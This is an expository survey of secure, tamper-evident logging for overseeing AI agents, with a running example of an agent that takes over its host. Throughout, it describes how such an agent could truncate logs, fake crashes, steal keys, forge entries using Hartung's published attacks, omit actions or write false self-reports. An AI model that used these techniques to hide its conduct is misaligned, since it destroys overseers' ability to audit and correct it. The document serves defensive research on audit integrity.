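A log may lack a closing entry because the machine crashed. Operating systems hold recent writes in memory before putting them on disk, so a crash destroys the newest entries. It can also leave the system without a key if it happens after the old key is deleted but before the new one reaches the disk. An agent can imitate this damage by truncating the log, deleting the keys and crashing the machine.

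*Secure Logging with Crash Tolerance* (Blass and Noubir, 2017) describes SLiC, a logger designed to distinguish crashes from attacks. SLiC encrypts each entry and writes it to a pseudo-random position in the file. An attacker can't find the entries it wants to remove, so it can only delete at random. The verifier can reproduce the positions and check whether the missing entries are the last ones written, as in a real crash, or a random selection, as in an attack.

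Blass and Noubir's attacker sees the file only once, at the time of the attack. Avizheh, Safavi-Naini and Li (2019), in *Secure Logging with Security against Adaptive Crash Attack*, considered an insider who chooses what the host logs and sees the file after every entry. An AI agent with read access to its log fits this description quite well. Such an attacker can save a copy of SLiC's file at any point, then later restore it, delete the keys and crash the machine. The scrambling doesn't help, because the old file is valid. Avizheh and colleagues show that the earlier schemes they examined, including those of Bellare and Yee, Schneier and Kelsey, and Ma and Tsudik, fail against this attacker. They fail even if the host keeps its keys in memory that the attacker can't read before the takeover, since the attacker can delete the keys afterwards and blame the crash.

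Their own construction needs that protected memory and uses two keys. One changes with every entry. The other, slower key changes with probability 1/m at each entry, and the host decides when to change it by hashing it with the entry number. Because the slower key changes rarely, a real crash is unlikely to interrupt its update. The verifier therefore requires this key to be present after a crash and checks that it matches the length of the log. If the agent cuts the log back far enough, the matching key is one that the host has already erased.

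Let c be the largest number of entries that a real crash could destroy. No scheme of this kind can protect those. If the attacker removes c + d entries and leaves the slower key in place, the chance that the verifier accepts the result is at most

(1 − 1/m)^d × 1 / (⌊c/m⌋ + 1)

where ⌊c/m⌋ is c/m rounded down. Avizheh and colleagues assume that writes wait up to 30 seconds in memory. At one entry per second, c is then 30. Take m = 30 as well. To hide the email, the agent must remove 931 entries, and its chance of success is about one in 37 trillion. But if it removes only the last 40 entries, to hide how it took over, the bound is 36 per cent. With m = 10, this falls to about 9 per cent, but the slower key changes more often, so an honest crash is more likely to destroy it and look like an attack. Avizheh and colleagues suggest using several slower keys to reduce that risk.

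In their tests, they set both c and m to about 16,000, based on a maximum of 500 events a second sent over a network. At those settings, an attacker would have up to an 18 per cent chance of removing some 33,000 entries, a little over a minute of activity at that rate. The proof therefore protects older entries well but the most recent ones poorly. A host that forces each entry onto the disk before the agent's next action would lose fewer entries in a real crash, which would make c smaller and let the agent blame fewer missing entries on a crash.

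The construction is fairly quick. A Python version logged about a million entries in 40 seconds on a desktop computer, compared with 95 seconds for SLiC and 2 seconds for an unprotected log. The construction also leaves the entries readable and in order, whereas anyone searching a SLiC log must first decrypt and reorder it.

### Verifiers who cannot forge

All the tags described so far rely on a secret that the host and the verifier share, and anyone who holds it can forge the log. This may be acceptable within one company, but not when a customer and an operator dispute what an agent did, because each can accuse the other of forging the log.

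Schneier and Kelsey tried to let auditors check a log without the secret. The auditor recomputes the hash chain, which requires no key, and sends the last hash and tag to a trusted machine for confirmation. Ma and Tsudik found an attack on this. In the running example, the agent changes entry 300, recomputes the hashes up to entry 1,230 and adds an entry 1,231 with a correct tag, which it can make because it has A(1231). The hash chain is consistent and the trusted machine confirms the last tag. Neither the auditor nor the trusted machine checks the tags on entries 300 to 1,230, which are wrong.

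This attack also works against a verifier that holds the secret but checks only the last tag. That tag authenticates the earlier entries only if the host made it before the takeover. Since the verifier usually can't know when a takeover happened, it should check every tag. A running tag avoids the problem because µ(1230) already incorporates the original tag for entry 300.

Ma and Tsudik's shared-secret scheme uses two running tags with separate keys. An auditor receives the initial key for one tag and can check the log without the server. The auditor could also forge that tag, but not the other, which only the trusted server can check. A dishonest auditor could therefore fool other auditors until the server examined the log.

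*Logcrypt* (Holt and Seamons, 2005) separates the creation of a log from its verification. It resembles Schneier and Kelsey's scheme but uses digital signatures instead of tags. The host signs with private keys that it changes and erases, and outsiders need only the public keys to check the log. A host can do this with an ordinary signature scheme by generating a batch of key pairs, publishing the public keys and erasing each private key after use. Ma and Tsudik suggest using the last private key in a batch to sign the next batch of public keys.

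An outsider also needs to know that the public keys belong to the host. Otherwise the agent could generate new keys and sign an invented log. In Ma and Tsudik's scheme, a certification authority (an organisation that vouches for public keys) signs a certificate naming the log, its creator and its starting time. The host makes this certificate the first entry.

Logcrypt does not prevent truncation. Holt acknowledged this and proposed metronome entries, which record the current time at regular intervals. A verifier who finds no metronome entry after minute 4 can tell that the log stopped early, but not whether a crash caused it.

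Ma and Tsudik also applied their running-tag idea to signatures. In one version, each signature is a number in a mathematical group, and the host multiplies every new signature into a running product. To remove entry 300's signature from the product, the agent would have to divide by that signature, which it can't compute without the old private key. Hartung cites a proof that removing signatures this way is as hard as a standard problem in cryptography.

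Yavuz, Ning and Reiter designed another aggregate scheme, BAF (Blind-Aggregate-Forward), because they found that existing public-key schemes required too much computation. Signing with BAF takes very little computation, but the public key grows with the number of key periods. Their later scheme, LogFAS, takes less computation to verify and keeps the public key small. However, the host must store a secret key that grows with the number of entries it may have to sign, and the signature grows with the log. A central service generates the keys for every host, so an agent that took over that service could forge any host's log.

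Outsiders often shouldn't see the whole log, because it may contain other customers' data. Hartung designed a scheme for signed excerpts in which each entry belongs to one or more categories, and the host numbers the entries separately within each category. An operator could put every email sent for one customer into a category and give that customer only those entries. If the operator left out the email in entry 300, the customer would see a gap in the numbers. The numbering therefore lets the customer check that the excerpt contains every matching entry in the log, provided the host put each entry in the right category.

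### What public verification costs

Ma and Tsudik tested three aggregate signature schemes on a 1.73 GHz laptop in 2008. BLS-FssAgg uses the running product described above. BM-FssAgg adapts an older signature scheme by Bellare and Miner, and AR-FssAgg adapts one by Abdalla and Reyzin.

| Scheme | Signing an entry and updating the key | Verifying 10,000 entries | Values the host stores | Hartung's finding |
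|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLS-FssAgg | 30 milliseconds | 331 seconds | 2 | Provably secure under standard assumptions |
| BM-FssAgg | 5.6 milliseconds | 21 seconds | 163 | Secret key recoverable |
| AR-FssAgg | 11.7 milliseconds | 81 seconds | 3 | Secret key recoverable |

Hartung broke both of the faster schemes. BLS-FssAgg also has a drawback that the table doesn't show. Its public key, as Hartung describes it, contains a separate value for every key period.

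Shared-key tags need far less computation. QuickLog's verifier needs 73 nanoseconds per entry on newer hardware, while BLS-FssAgg's needed 33 milliseconds on the laptop. At BLS-FssAgg's speed, verifying a day's log of 2.76 million events from the web server would take about 25 hours, so the verifier would fall steadily behind. An agent that writes one entry per second produces 86,400 entries a day, which the laptop could verify in about 48 minutes. Signing each entry would take the laptop 30 milliseconds.

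Storage matters even less for most agents. Schneier and Kelsey's scheme adds a hash and a tag to each entry. Ma and Tsudik estimate that these total 64 bytes, which comes to about 5.5 megabytes a day at one entry per second. That is a lot for the medical implants and sensors Ma and Tsudik were concerned about, but an agent's host usually has room for it.

### Hartung's attacks on schemes with published proofs

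*Attacks on Secure Logging Schemes* (Hartung, 2017) presents four attacks on the schemes LogFAS, BM-FssAgg and AR-FssAgg. All three had appeared at peer-reviewed conferences with security proofs. BM-FssAgg and AR-FssAgg had been public for nine years and LogFAS for five.

The main attack on LogFAS needs only school algebra. To check a log of n entries, the verifier tests whether

R(1) × R(2) × … × R(n) = M × B^z × α^s (mod p)

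The R values, M and s come from the signature. B and α are public, and z is a combined hash of the entries. The verifier has no separate check on M, so a forger can choose whichever M makes the two sides equal. Suppose an agent has a signed log of 1,230 entries and replaces entry 300. It computes the new z and then sets

M = R(1) × R(2) × … × R(n) × B^(−z) × α^(−s) (mod p)

The verifier accepts the altered log. The forgery uses no secret key, so the agent needs only write access to the log file, not control of the host. LogFAS therefore lacks even the security of an ordinary signature scheme, let alone forward integrity. The agent can change everything except the number of entries, which the signature covers through a separately signed token.

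Another attack on LogFAS swaps these tokens between two hosts whose logs have the same length. Each log then appears to come from the other host, because the token is the only part of the signature tied to the host's identity. The scheme's security definition didn't cover this kind of deception, so the attack doesn't contradict the proof.

Hartung's forgery contradicts the security proof for LogFAS. The proof was meant to show that anyone who could forge a LogFAS signature could also forge a Schnorr signature, a well-studied type that cryptographers believe to be secure. It assumed that a forged log would always contain a valid Schnorr signature on the new entry. Hartung's forgery leaves the relevant values, R and s, unchanged. They don't form a valid Schnorr signature on the new entry, so the forger has broken LogFAS without breaking Schnorr's scheme.

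The attacks on BM-FssAgg and AR-FssAgg recover the secret key itself. In BM-FssAgg, the key for period j consists of a number r(j) and a further secret number for each bit of a hash. With SHA-256, that makes 257 secret numbers. The host signs an entry by hashing it and multiplying r(j) by the secret numbers for which the hash has a 1. It updates the key by squaring all 257 numbers modulo a large number N. Hartung's attack has three steps:

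1. Divide each running signature by the one before it, which gives the signatures on single entries.
2. Square the older signatures as many times as necessary to bring them all to the same key period.
3. Treat each signature as an equation in the same 257 unknowns, and solve for them once there are enough equations.

The original Bellare–Miner scheme resists this because it picks a fresh random r for each signature. Every new equation then adds a new unknown, so there are never enough equations to solve the system. To make signatures easy to combine, BM-FssAgg replaced the random values with a chain in which each r is the square of the last. AR-FssAgg made a similar change to the Abdalla–Reyzin scheme. Hartung states that the attacks don't carry over to either original scheme.

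On an office PC, the attack on BM-FssAgg with SHA-256 needed 259 signatures on average and took a little over three minutes. With the longer hash SHA-512, it needed at most 522 signatures and 50 minutes. AR-FssAgg has only two secret numbers, so seven signatures were enough in all 250 trials, and each attack took less than 0.05 seconds.

These attacks suit an AI agent better than a late intruder, who would find only the latest running signature. If the host in the running example used BM-FssAgg and the agent copied the running signature after each entry, it would probably have enough signatures about 40 seconds before it sent the email. It could then calculate the key for that period and all later keys. Once it could write to the log file, it could replace entry 300, or truncate the log and continue it with invented entries. With AR-FssAgg, it could do this for almost the entire log.

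The proofs for these two schemes were meant to show that a successful forger could be used to find the prime factors of N, which is believed to be hard. Such a proof must construct a factoring program that is given only N. Hartung found that the proofs also let this program request signatures, which only the holder of the secret key can make. The proofs therefore don't show that forging signatures is as hard as factoring N without access to signatures.

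Hartung's research began when a colleague, Alexander Koch, questioned the BM-FssAgg proof. Peer review had missed an error in each of the three proofs, so a published proof is better evidence once other cryptographers have tried to break it. The definition behind a proof also needs checking. The LogFAS definition addressed truncation, but it didn't count a log with only entries 1 and 3 as a forgery if the host had signed entries 1, 2 and 3. An agent could therefore have deleted the email from the middle of the log even if the proof had been correct.

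BM-FssAgg and AR-FssAgg also show that a proof for one scheme gives little assurance about a modified version. Using a well-studied signature scheme unchanged as a component, as Logcrypt does, is safer. Hartung's excerpt scheme does the same, accepts any forward-secure signature scheme, and has a proof that covers truncation. The compact signatures that motivated the broken designs would save a typical agent's host a few megabytes a day, too little to justify relying on newer and less tested cryptography.

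## Arguments about what no log can show once the agent controls the host

A logging scheme with a correct proof and faultless code can still accept false entries, because an agent that controls the host can write them. The agent can also omit events, and the log's only record of some of its actions before the takeover may be the agent's own account. Better cryptography alone doesn't remove these limits. Each follows from a few premises, and avoiding it means changing the system so that one of them no longer holds.

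### False entries with valid tags

The simplest argument has three premises:

1. The verifier accepts an entry if its tag is correct for its position.
2. After the takeover, the agent holds the current key and can derive every later one.
3. The verifier learns what happened only from the log.

The verifier will therefore accept whatever the agent writes. Suppose the agent in the running example takes over after entry 1,230 and spends the rest of the hour copying a customer database, while adding one false entry per second about reading documentation. By the end of the hour, the log has 3,600 entries, all with correct tags, and the last 2,370 are invented.

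Schneier and Kelsey thought a few moments' reflection was enough to see that no cryptographic mechanism can protect entries written after the attack. Yavuz, Ning and Reiter (2012) agree in *BAF and FI-BAF*, but a footnote allows an exception if a remote trusted party, or local hardware that resists intrusion, periodically checks the host.

In the key-insulated schemes they cite, a second device holds a master secret, and the host needs that device to obtain each new key. This makes the second premise false. An agent that copied the key for minute 21 and then lost control of the host could forge entries for that minute but not for later ones. But while the agent controls the host, it can request each new key just as the honest logging software did. To stop this, the second device would have to detect that something was wrong with the host, which a device that only hands out keys can't do.

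Sending entries to another machine doesn't help here either, since the agent can send false entries as easily as it can store them. Remote logging does help protect entries sent before the takeover, because the agent would have to break into a second machine to change them. *Runtime Verification for Trustworthy Computing* (2023) understates this benefit when it objects more broadly that remote logging may simply move the problem elsewhere on the network. For entries sent after the takeover, the verifier needs a machine that observed the agent's actions directly, such as the database server in this example.

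### A trustworthy beginning of unknown length

The verifier in this example doesn't know that the takeover came after entry 1,230. All 3,600 tags are correct, so they don't show where the invented entries start. As far as the verifier can tell, the whole log could be trustworthy, or only the first 1,230 entries, or none of it. Checking more often doesn't help, because a check at minute 25 would succeed just as one at minute 15 would.

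*Strong Forward Security* makes the same point about keys in general, that forward-secure systems are vulnerable from the time a key is stolen until the theft is detected. An agent could exploit the uncertainty by making the break-in seem later or earlier than it was. At entry 3,000, it could invent a break-in by an outsider, so that the verifier trusts entries 1,231 to 2,999. Or it could report finding traces of a break-in at minute 3. It still couldn't alter entry 300, but the verifier would have a reason to disbelieve that entry.

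Outside evidence can narrow the range from both ends. Suppose the database server recorded a bulk export to this host 20 minutes and 40 seconds into the run, while entry 1,240 shows the agent reading documentation. Either the logging software malfunctioned or the takeover came before entry 1,240. To set the other end, the verifier needs evidence that the host was still sound at some moment. If the cloud provider inspected the machine's disk and memory from outside at minute 15 and correctly found nothing wrong, the first 900 entries are trustworthy and only the next 339 are in doubt. An inspection by software on the host would be weaker evidence, because an agent with kernel control could falsify the result.

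Sometimes the log itself contains evidence of when the host was compromised. Schneier and Kelsey expected a host to log warnings of attempted break-ins, which a successful attacker would want to remove. If every entry uses a new key, the agent can't remove such a warning and continue the log unnoticed. But Schneier and Kelsey conceded that an attack might succeed without leaving any entry, so nobody can be certain from the log that a machine was uncompromised at a given time.

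Cryptographers have also proposed covert alarms for smart cards, and the idea works for logs with shared-key tags. When the host detects an attempted break-in, it replaces its current key with a random one. The agent can't tell that the key was replaced, because the host has erased the older keys that would reveal it. Every later tag is wrong, so the verifier can see when the alarm went off. However, any entries between the alarm and the takeover lose their protection, and the alarm works only if the host detects the attempt.

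Schneier and Kelsey describe how hosts can act as witnesses for each other. One host sends its latest hash-chain value and the time to a neighbour. The neighbour checks that the time is roughly right, records the value in its own log, and sends back its own latest value, which the first host records. If two hosts do this every minute, an agent that takes over one of them can't change at minute 50 what it invented for minute 30, because the neighbour already has the hash. The agent has to commit to each false entry before it knows what other evidence will turn up.

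Sending log hashes to a second host makes contradictions more likely, but it doesn't show when the takeover happened, since a captured host can still send its hashes on time. It also gives little protection if one administrator password opens both hosts.

### Actions that never reached the log

An agent's log can't show that it is complete, even if the agent never takes over the host. Zhao's short proof compares two versions of the same month. In the first, a person approved every external email the agent sent in March. In the second, the agent also sent one that nobody approved and didn't log it. The agent's log is identical in both cases, but the claim that a person approved every external email is true only in the first.

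A checker that reads only this log must reach the same verdict in both cases. "Supported" would be wrong in the second case and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so the only sound verdict is "undecidable". Signatures, hash chains and even checkpoints held by an outsider don't change this, because they cover only log entries and the extra email has no entry.

Zhao assumes that the agent may omit actions from the log but never invents them. That is too optimistic after a takeover, but the proof still holds without the assumption, because letting the agent invent entries only increases the number of histories consistent with the same log. Another of Zhao's results does depend on this assumption. It says that a single unapproved email refutes the claim that every email was approved, provided the log of approvals is complete. If the agent can invent entries, its own log no longer proves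 that the email existed, so the verifier needs evidence from elsewhere.

Logs can also be incomplete without dishonesty. Dai and colleagues ran SWE-agent, a widely used harness for coding agents, and found that its records were missing tool calls in 19 of 28 runs. For instance, if the model requested several tool calls in one reply, the harness rejected the reply and asked for a single call. It recorded neither the original reply nor the rejection, and the record looked complete.

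The best remedy is a record kept by a system that the action must go through. If every external email passes through a mail gateway, the verifier can compare the gateway's log with the agent's to find emails that the agent's log omits and emails that it lists but that may never have been sent.

Comparing the agent's log with an outside record may reveal a discrepancy without explaining it. In one of Zhao's cases, the gateway recorded a fourth email that was missing from the agent's log. The agent may have bypassed its logger, the logger may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the same account. Zhao suggests having the gateway record which program sent each email. The outside record can also have gaps. In another of Zhao's cases, a storage migration lost one hour of the approval server's log, so the lack of a recorded approval for that hour doesn't show that nobody gave one.

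Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026), in *HANSARD*, propose recording agents at five points: calls to the model, calls to tools, messages between agents, writes to memory, and delegation of tasks. Recorders outside the agents' control number the entries separately at each point, so a missing entry leaves a gap in the numbering. This works only for the channels the recorders monitor. If an agent finds another way to send an email, as Kodathala's agents did with their built-in tools, the email never gets a number, so its absence from the log leaves no gap.

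Sardianos and colleagues therefore propose that the operator publish a signed list of the channels it monitors and the ones it knows it does not, before the system starts. An investigator could then distinguish evidence that has disappeared from evidence that nobody planned to collect.

Bindschaedler and colleagues state explicitly that their recorder does not aim for completeness, but suggest that isolated hardware could prove to a verifier that the gateway was running unmodified code. The verifier would then not have to take the operator's word that nobody had disabled the gateway. The recorder would still miss actions taken outside the gateway.

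More complete records also contain more sensitive data. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that a full log can hold personal data and access token details, which make it a valuable target. Zhao recommends that the second record contain only the fields needed to check the claim.

### Valid tags on untrue entries

The host tags an entry without checking whether it is true. If the agent supplied the text, a valid tag shows only that nobody has changed the agent's words since they were tagged. For example, an agent that writes a status report after each step might falsely write "Sent the weekly summary to the client" in entry 300. Forward integrity protects this statement as well as it would a true one, and even the agent can't alter it later without detection.

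A gateway that handled the tool call would have recorded the outside address and a hash of the confidential file. That entry would be much better evidence because the agent had no chance to describe the email in its own words. Sardianos and colleagues regard an agent's explanations of its behaviour as "artifacts requiring explanation, not testimony". They keep these explanations in the record but don't use them to establish what caused an incident.

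Readers don't reliably distinguish an agent's own words from other evidence in a record. Dai and colleagues asked three language models to examine agents' records and cite their evidence. The models overestimated the share of that evidence that came from something other than the agent's own words, by 18, 46 and 55 percentage points. When asked only what had happened, one model quoted a sentence the harness had invented as the agent's own report in all 14 runs that contained one.

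A gateway's entry can also mislead because it records a request, which may not match what happens. Pirch and colleagues point out that a malicious skill, an add-on that gives an agent new abilities, could replace a trusted tool with its own version. The gateway would then record a call to the trusted tool even though a different program ran.

Records of approval have a similar weakness. In Zhao's example, the confirmation from the agent's chat window shows only that the interface logged it under a user's account. A permission from a separate authorisation server, naming the recipient and the file, is much better evidence of approval, though neither record shows what the person understood.

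Dai and colleagues tested how much an independent record helps to detect alterations. They kept a ledger of every message between the harness and the model, every process started and every file changed. A program compared the ledger with the harness's record in both directions, using rules fixed before the runs. It found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. Without the ledger, and on a different set of records, the most discriminating of the three examiners caught 49 per cent of the alterations, with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate.

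The researchers also gave a model the comparison rules and asked it to add statements that would go unnoticed. It failed in all 65 attempts that used new text but succeeded in all 35 that reused a genuine sentence from the record. They then changed the program so that each item in the ledger could match only one item in the record, and the next 50 attempts failed.

In a harder experiment, the harness changed a failed test result to a pass before showing it to the model, so the messages in the ledger contained the same false result as the harness's record. But the ledger also had the test program's exit code, which indicates success or failure. This exposed the falsification in all 11 runs that had a failed result to change. The exit code was the only information the ledger took directly from a program's output, so a subtler change could have gone undetected, especially in the last output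 of a run, which never goes back to the model.

These results assume that the harness can't write to the ledger or reach the model by another route. Dai and colleagues enforced this with separate database accounts and a restricted network. If an agent took over the machine holding the ledger, the verifier would need a copy held by somebody else. The model provider had copies of the messages for all 708 calls, and they matched the ledger byte for byte. Sardianos and colleagues argue that nobody can defeat a dishonest recorder within a single organisation's systems, and that the most one can do is compare its records with those of other organisations and look for contradictions.

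### Agents that can read the key from the start

If the agent can read the key in the first period, Bellare and Yee's theorem still holds but covers no entries, because forward integrity protects only entries from earlier periods and there are none.

This can happen when the logger runs inside the harness, under the same user account as the agent's tools. In the running example, the agent might read A(1) with a shell command in its first second. It can then derive A(300) and replace entry 300 as soon as it can write to the log file. It doesn't need administrator rights, and there is no break-in that anyone could detect or date.

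Yavuz and colleagues describe the loggers in the older models as "honest until they are compromised". In those models, the intruder arrives from outside at a definite moment, perhaps over a network connection that another system recorded. Even the insider studied by Avizheh and colleagues doesn't have the keys until the takeover. But an AI agent often reads files on the machine as part of its job. Protection ends when the agent first reads the key, which may be long before it does anything that looks like an attack.

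Pirch and colleagues examined four widely used agent systems and found that all of them enforced file permissions at the same privilege level as the code that processes input. Only one had even partial system logging. Some agents of this type can also modify their own code. Hiding the key from such an agent isn't enough, because it could edit the logger to save a copy of the key after the next restart.

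If the agent has stolen a signing key but the genuine logger is still running, some signature schemes can reveal the theft. Itkis (2003), in *Cryptographic Tamper Evidence*, designed schemes in which comparing two signatures shows that one is forged, even if the forger has learned every secret. The comparison may not show which one is forged. The method also can't help after a full takeover, because no genuine logger remains to produce a signature for comparison.

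Separating the logger from the agent keeps the agent from stealing the logger's key. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) cites two requirements in SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls: organisations must separate duties, and they must protect audit records from unauthorised changes and deletion. For an agent, this means running the logger under an account that the agent's tools can't use. That account should own the key, the log, the logger's code and the script that starts it. Forward integrity then protects the entries written before the agent gains administrator rights.

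Running the logger under a separate account protects the key, but the agent's process could still send the logger a false description of what the agent did. The logger should therefore carry out the tool calls as well as record them. If it also holds the only password for an email account, the agent can't send email from that account without going through the logger.

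## Attacks and measurements on operating-system loggers

An agent that can neither steal the logger's key nor forge old tags may still find entries that have no tag yet. An operating system usually protects a log entry some time after the event it describes. With Linux's audit facility, an entry takes this path:

1. A program makes a system call, and a filter decides from the operator's rules whether to log it.
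2. The kernel creates the entry and puts it in a buffer in memory.
3. A kernel thread later takes the entry out of the buffer and passes it to auditd, a logging program outside the kernel.
4. A secure logger attached to that program seals the entry, which means giving it a tag, and writes it to disk.

The program that made the call doesn't wait for the last two steps. This keeps the machine fast but leaves a delay between an event and its log entry, which *Logging to the Danger Zone* (Paccagnella, Liao and colleagues, 2020) puts at 25 to 250 milliseconds. If the agent takes over during that delay, it controls the memory where the entries are waiting. It can change or remove them, and the logger will then seal whatever is left with the correct key.

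Bellare and Yee's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers only entries that already have a tag. According to *Logging to the Danger Zone*, all earlier proposals assumed that an event reaches the protected log the moment it happens. The paper tested this assumption on existing audit systems and found it false. Hoang and colleagues conclude from this result that every Linux logging system then in use was broken.

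In the running example, the harness writes one entry per second, so a delay of 250 milliseconds exposes one entry at most. A kernel-level log is much denser, because a single step by the agent can cause thousands of system calls. In *Sealing the Window*, Mishra and Sekar tested loggers with a simulated mail server that produced about 96,000 events per second. At that rate, the same delay would leave about 24,000 entries waiting.

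### KennyLoggings: sealing before the buffer

Paccagnella and colleagues' own logger, KennyLoggings, seals each entry inside the kernel before it enters the buffer. By the time an agent can read the buffer, every entry there has a tag made with a key that the kernel has already erased. This leaves only the entry that the kernel is currently processing exposed.

Zhao and colleagues state that their own design still assumes there is enough time to seal the entries that record an attack after the kernel creates them and before the attacker gains control. This assumption is much weaker than the one Paccagnella and colleagues disproved, because a tag takes well under a microsecond to compute.

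Paccagnella and colleagues found that sealing in the kernel adds 340 nanoseconds to each logged system call. They also tested two web servers, the Redis database and the mail server simulation. *Logging to the Danger Zone* reports an overhead of 8 to 11 per cent on such log-intensive applications.

KennyLoggings adds more delay when many threads are active. Each entry needs the next key in the sequence, so only one thread can seal an entry at a time while the others wait. In a test that repeatedly read a single byte, the added delay grew from about 20 per cent to about 48 per cent as the number of threads rose to eight.

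KennyLoggings also stores a tag with every entry. The tag is 8 bytes, but the audit format writes it as text with a label, which takes 19 bytes. This adds about 5 per cent to the storage needed for an average entry of 378 bytes. KennyLoggings computes keys in advance, and without this step performance drops by a further 8.6 per cent on average.

### QuickLog and QuickLog2

Hoang and colleagues also sealed log entries before they entered the buffer, but looked for faster cryptography. They wanted to use AES, which US government agencies are allowed to use, unlike the two algorithms in KennyLoggings. But AES needs some preparation whenever its key changes, so a logger that changes keys for every entry would have to repeat that preparation each time.

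Their solution is to run AES with a fixed key that everyone knows and to put the secret elsewhere. They split the entry into numbered blocks X(1) to X(m), each with 14 bytes of the entry, and compute

T = first τ bits of [K ⊕ π(X(1) ⊕ K) ⊕ … ⊕ π(X(m) ⊕ K)]

Here ⊕ is XOR, π is AES with the public key, and K is the secret key for this entry. K masks every input to AES and its output. The AES key never changes, so the processor prepares it only once.

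QuickLog stores one tag per entry, while QuickLog2 keeps only a single combined tag of 16 bytes. Sealing a 256-byte entry takes 362 nanoseconds with KennyLoggings, 366 with QuickLog and 205 with QuickLog2. In the two newer loggers, QuickLog and QuickLog2, 100 to 120 nanoseconds of that time is spent saving and restoring processor registers, which the kernel must do to use the fast AES instructions.

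Hoang and colleagues tested all three loggers on a server with two 18-core Intel Xeon processors and 192 gigabytes of memory, running Linux 3.10. The table gives the slowdown compared with an unmodified kernel.

| Workload | KennyLoggings | QuickLog | QuickLog2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four server programs, 30,000 requests one after another | 8.8–10.7% | 7.3–9.4% | 4.4–5.9% |
| Seven parallel scientific programs | 9.5–15.5% | 5.1–9.9% | 2.7–5.2% |

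Hoang and colleagues filtered out a type of short entry that repeats the command line, because the same information usually appears elsewhere. This favours QuickLog, which seals faster than KennyLoggings only when entries are larger than about 256 bytes. For the scientific programs, the filter raised the average entry size from 199 to 310 bytes. QuickLog2 is faster than KennyLoggings at every size they tested, so its advantage doesn't depend on the filter.

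QuickLog2 has the same small exposure window as KennyLoggings. The tests measured speed but not how many entries the system lost. The server programs produced only 3,000 to 11,000 log entries per second, which later proved very important.

### The same loggers under heavier load

Mishra and Sekar reran KennyLoggings and QuickLog2 on a 12-core Intel desktop processor with 64 gigabytes of memory. They tested the loggers with the mail server simulation, redis and a web server, and raised the load in proportion to the number of cores in use. The two loggers made the programs run 6 to 10 times slower on average with one core, and the overhead reached about 3,000 per cent with eight.

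These figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. Mishra and Sekar measured against a machine with no audit logging, so the figures include the overhead of auditd, which both loggers build on. But auditd alone added only about 40 to 50 per cent on one core and about 350 per cent on eight, so most of the slowdown came from sealing. The two loggers also need old kernels, so Mishra and Sekar ran them in virtual machines, although these had nearly all of the computer's cores and memory.

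The results differed mainly because of the load. When Mishra and Sekar lowered it to the level in the original papers, they also measured overheads of around 10 per cent. Hoang and colleagues had tested redis with a single client that produced a few thousand log entries per second, whereas the retest aimed for about 300,000. Both sets of measurements seem to be right, so an operator needs to know which load is closer to that of an agent's machine.

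Zhao and colleagues found the same weakness in QuickLog2 on different hardware. Programs used 16 to 895 per cent more processor time with QuickLog2 than without logging, and the system often crashed during repeated runs of the mail server simulation. Hoang, who helped design QuickLog2, is one of the researchers who reported these failures, so rivalry between research groups is unlikely to explain the findings.

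### Nitro and the problem of lost entries

An overloaded logger may also drop entries, which are then lost even if the kernel had already sealed them. Zhao and colleagues measured these losses on virtual machines with 36 processor cores and 300 gigabytes of memory, hosted on an AMD server. They ran seven stress tests with 16 threads, 30 times each. The table gives the share of log data lost in three of the tests. eAudit is a fast logger without cryptographic sealing, and Nitro is Zhao and colleagues' own design.

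| Logger | Mail server simulation | Repeated reads and writes | Compiling the Linux kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuickLog2 | 93.9% | 98.0% | 30.9% |
| eAudit with sealing added | 35.7% | 52.1% | 9.8% |
| eAudit | 1.9% | 4.9% | 0% |
| Nitro | 0.4% | 2.2% | 0% |

Zhao and colleagues trace QuickLog2's losses to auditd, which discards entries under load. Sealing delays entries in the kernel, so auditd falls further behind. They didn't test KennyLoggings, which uses auditd in the same way but may lose a different share of entries.

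The second row of the table comes from an experiment that added Nitro's sealing method to eAudit without redesigning the rest. This multiplied the overhead by about 5.8 and the losses by about 35. Fast cryptography alone was not enough, so Nitro's logging and sealing were designed together.

Nitro consists of small programs that Linux can load into a running kernel, so an operator doesn't have to rebuild the kernel, which KennyLoggings and QuickLog2 require. Linux doesn't give such programs access to the processor's AES instructions, so Nitro uses Chaskey, a lightweight authentication code. Nitro also shortens the log entries, which leaves much less data to seal. In the mail server simulation, its entries average 24 bytes, compared with 850 for auditd.

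At 16 threads, Nitro's use of a separate key for each processor core accounted for about 80 per cent of the differences in running time between the versions Zhao and colleagues compared. Better timing of transfers between buffers did more than the separate keys to reduce losses. Overall, Nitro's overhead was 10 to 25 times lower than the other loggers' in stress tests and 2 to 10 times lower with everyday programs such as a web browser.

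Nitro holds sealed entries in memory before writing them to disk. Each core passes its entries to a shared buffer every 200 milliseconds, and the shared buffer empties once a second. An agent that takes over the host can therefore destroy up to about 1.2 seconds of sealed entries before they reach the disk, and can also delete older entries from the disk. The running tag makes the loss detectable but can't be used to recover what the entries contained. Zhao and colleagues suggest combining Nitro with storage that the host can't rewrite, such as the HardLog device.

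Nitro occasionally stores an encrypted copy of the running tag so that the verifier can find the undamaged part of a log. The verifier looks for the last stored copy that matches and can trust everything before it. This worked every time in tests with two recorded attacks, each repeated 20 times, but Zhao and colleagues stored a tag after every entry in those tests. In normal use the copies are further apart, so the verifier may have to discard some genuine entries between the last matching copy and the damage.

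A variant, Nitro-R, saves more time by dropping an entry if the same process made the same call with the same arguments less than a second earlier. In the stress tests, it removed 88 per cent of redundant entries. The remaining log has valid tags but can't show how often an agent repeated an action within that second. Zhao and colleagues recommend the full version where integrity matters more.

### When a lost entry looks like a deleted one

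In KennyLoggings and QuickLog2, the position of an entry determines its key. Suppose the kernel seals entries 1 to 1,230 and the system then drops entry 700. The verifier checks entry 701 with the key for position 700, so that entry's tag and all later tags fail to match. Mishra and Sekar point out that one lost entry therefore makes the rest of the log impossible to verify. Nitro's running tags also depend on position, so an entry lost after sealing should cause the same problem on that core.

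If logs that nobody has tampered with regularly fail verification after a busy hour, operators will stop treating a failure as a sign of tampering.

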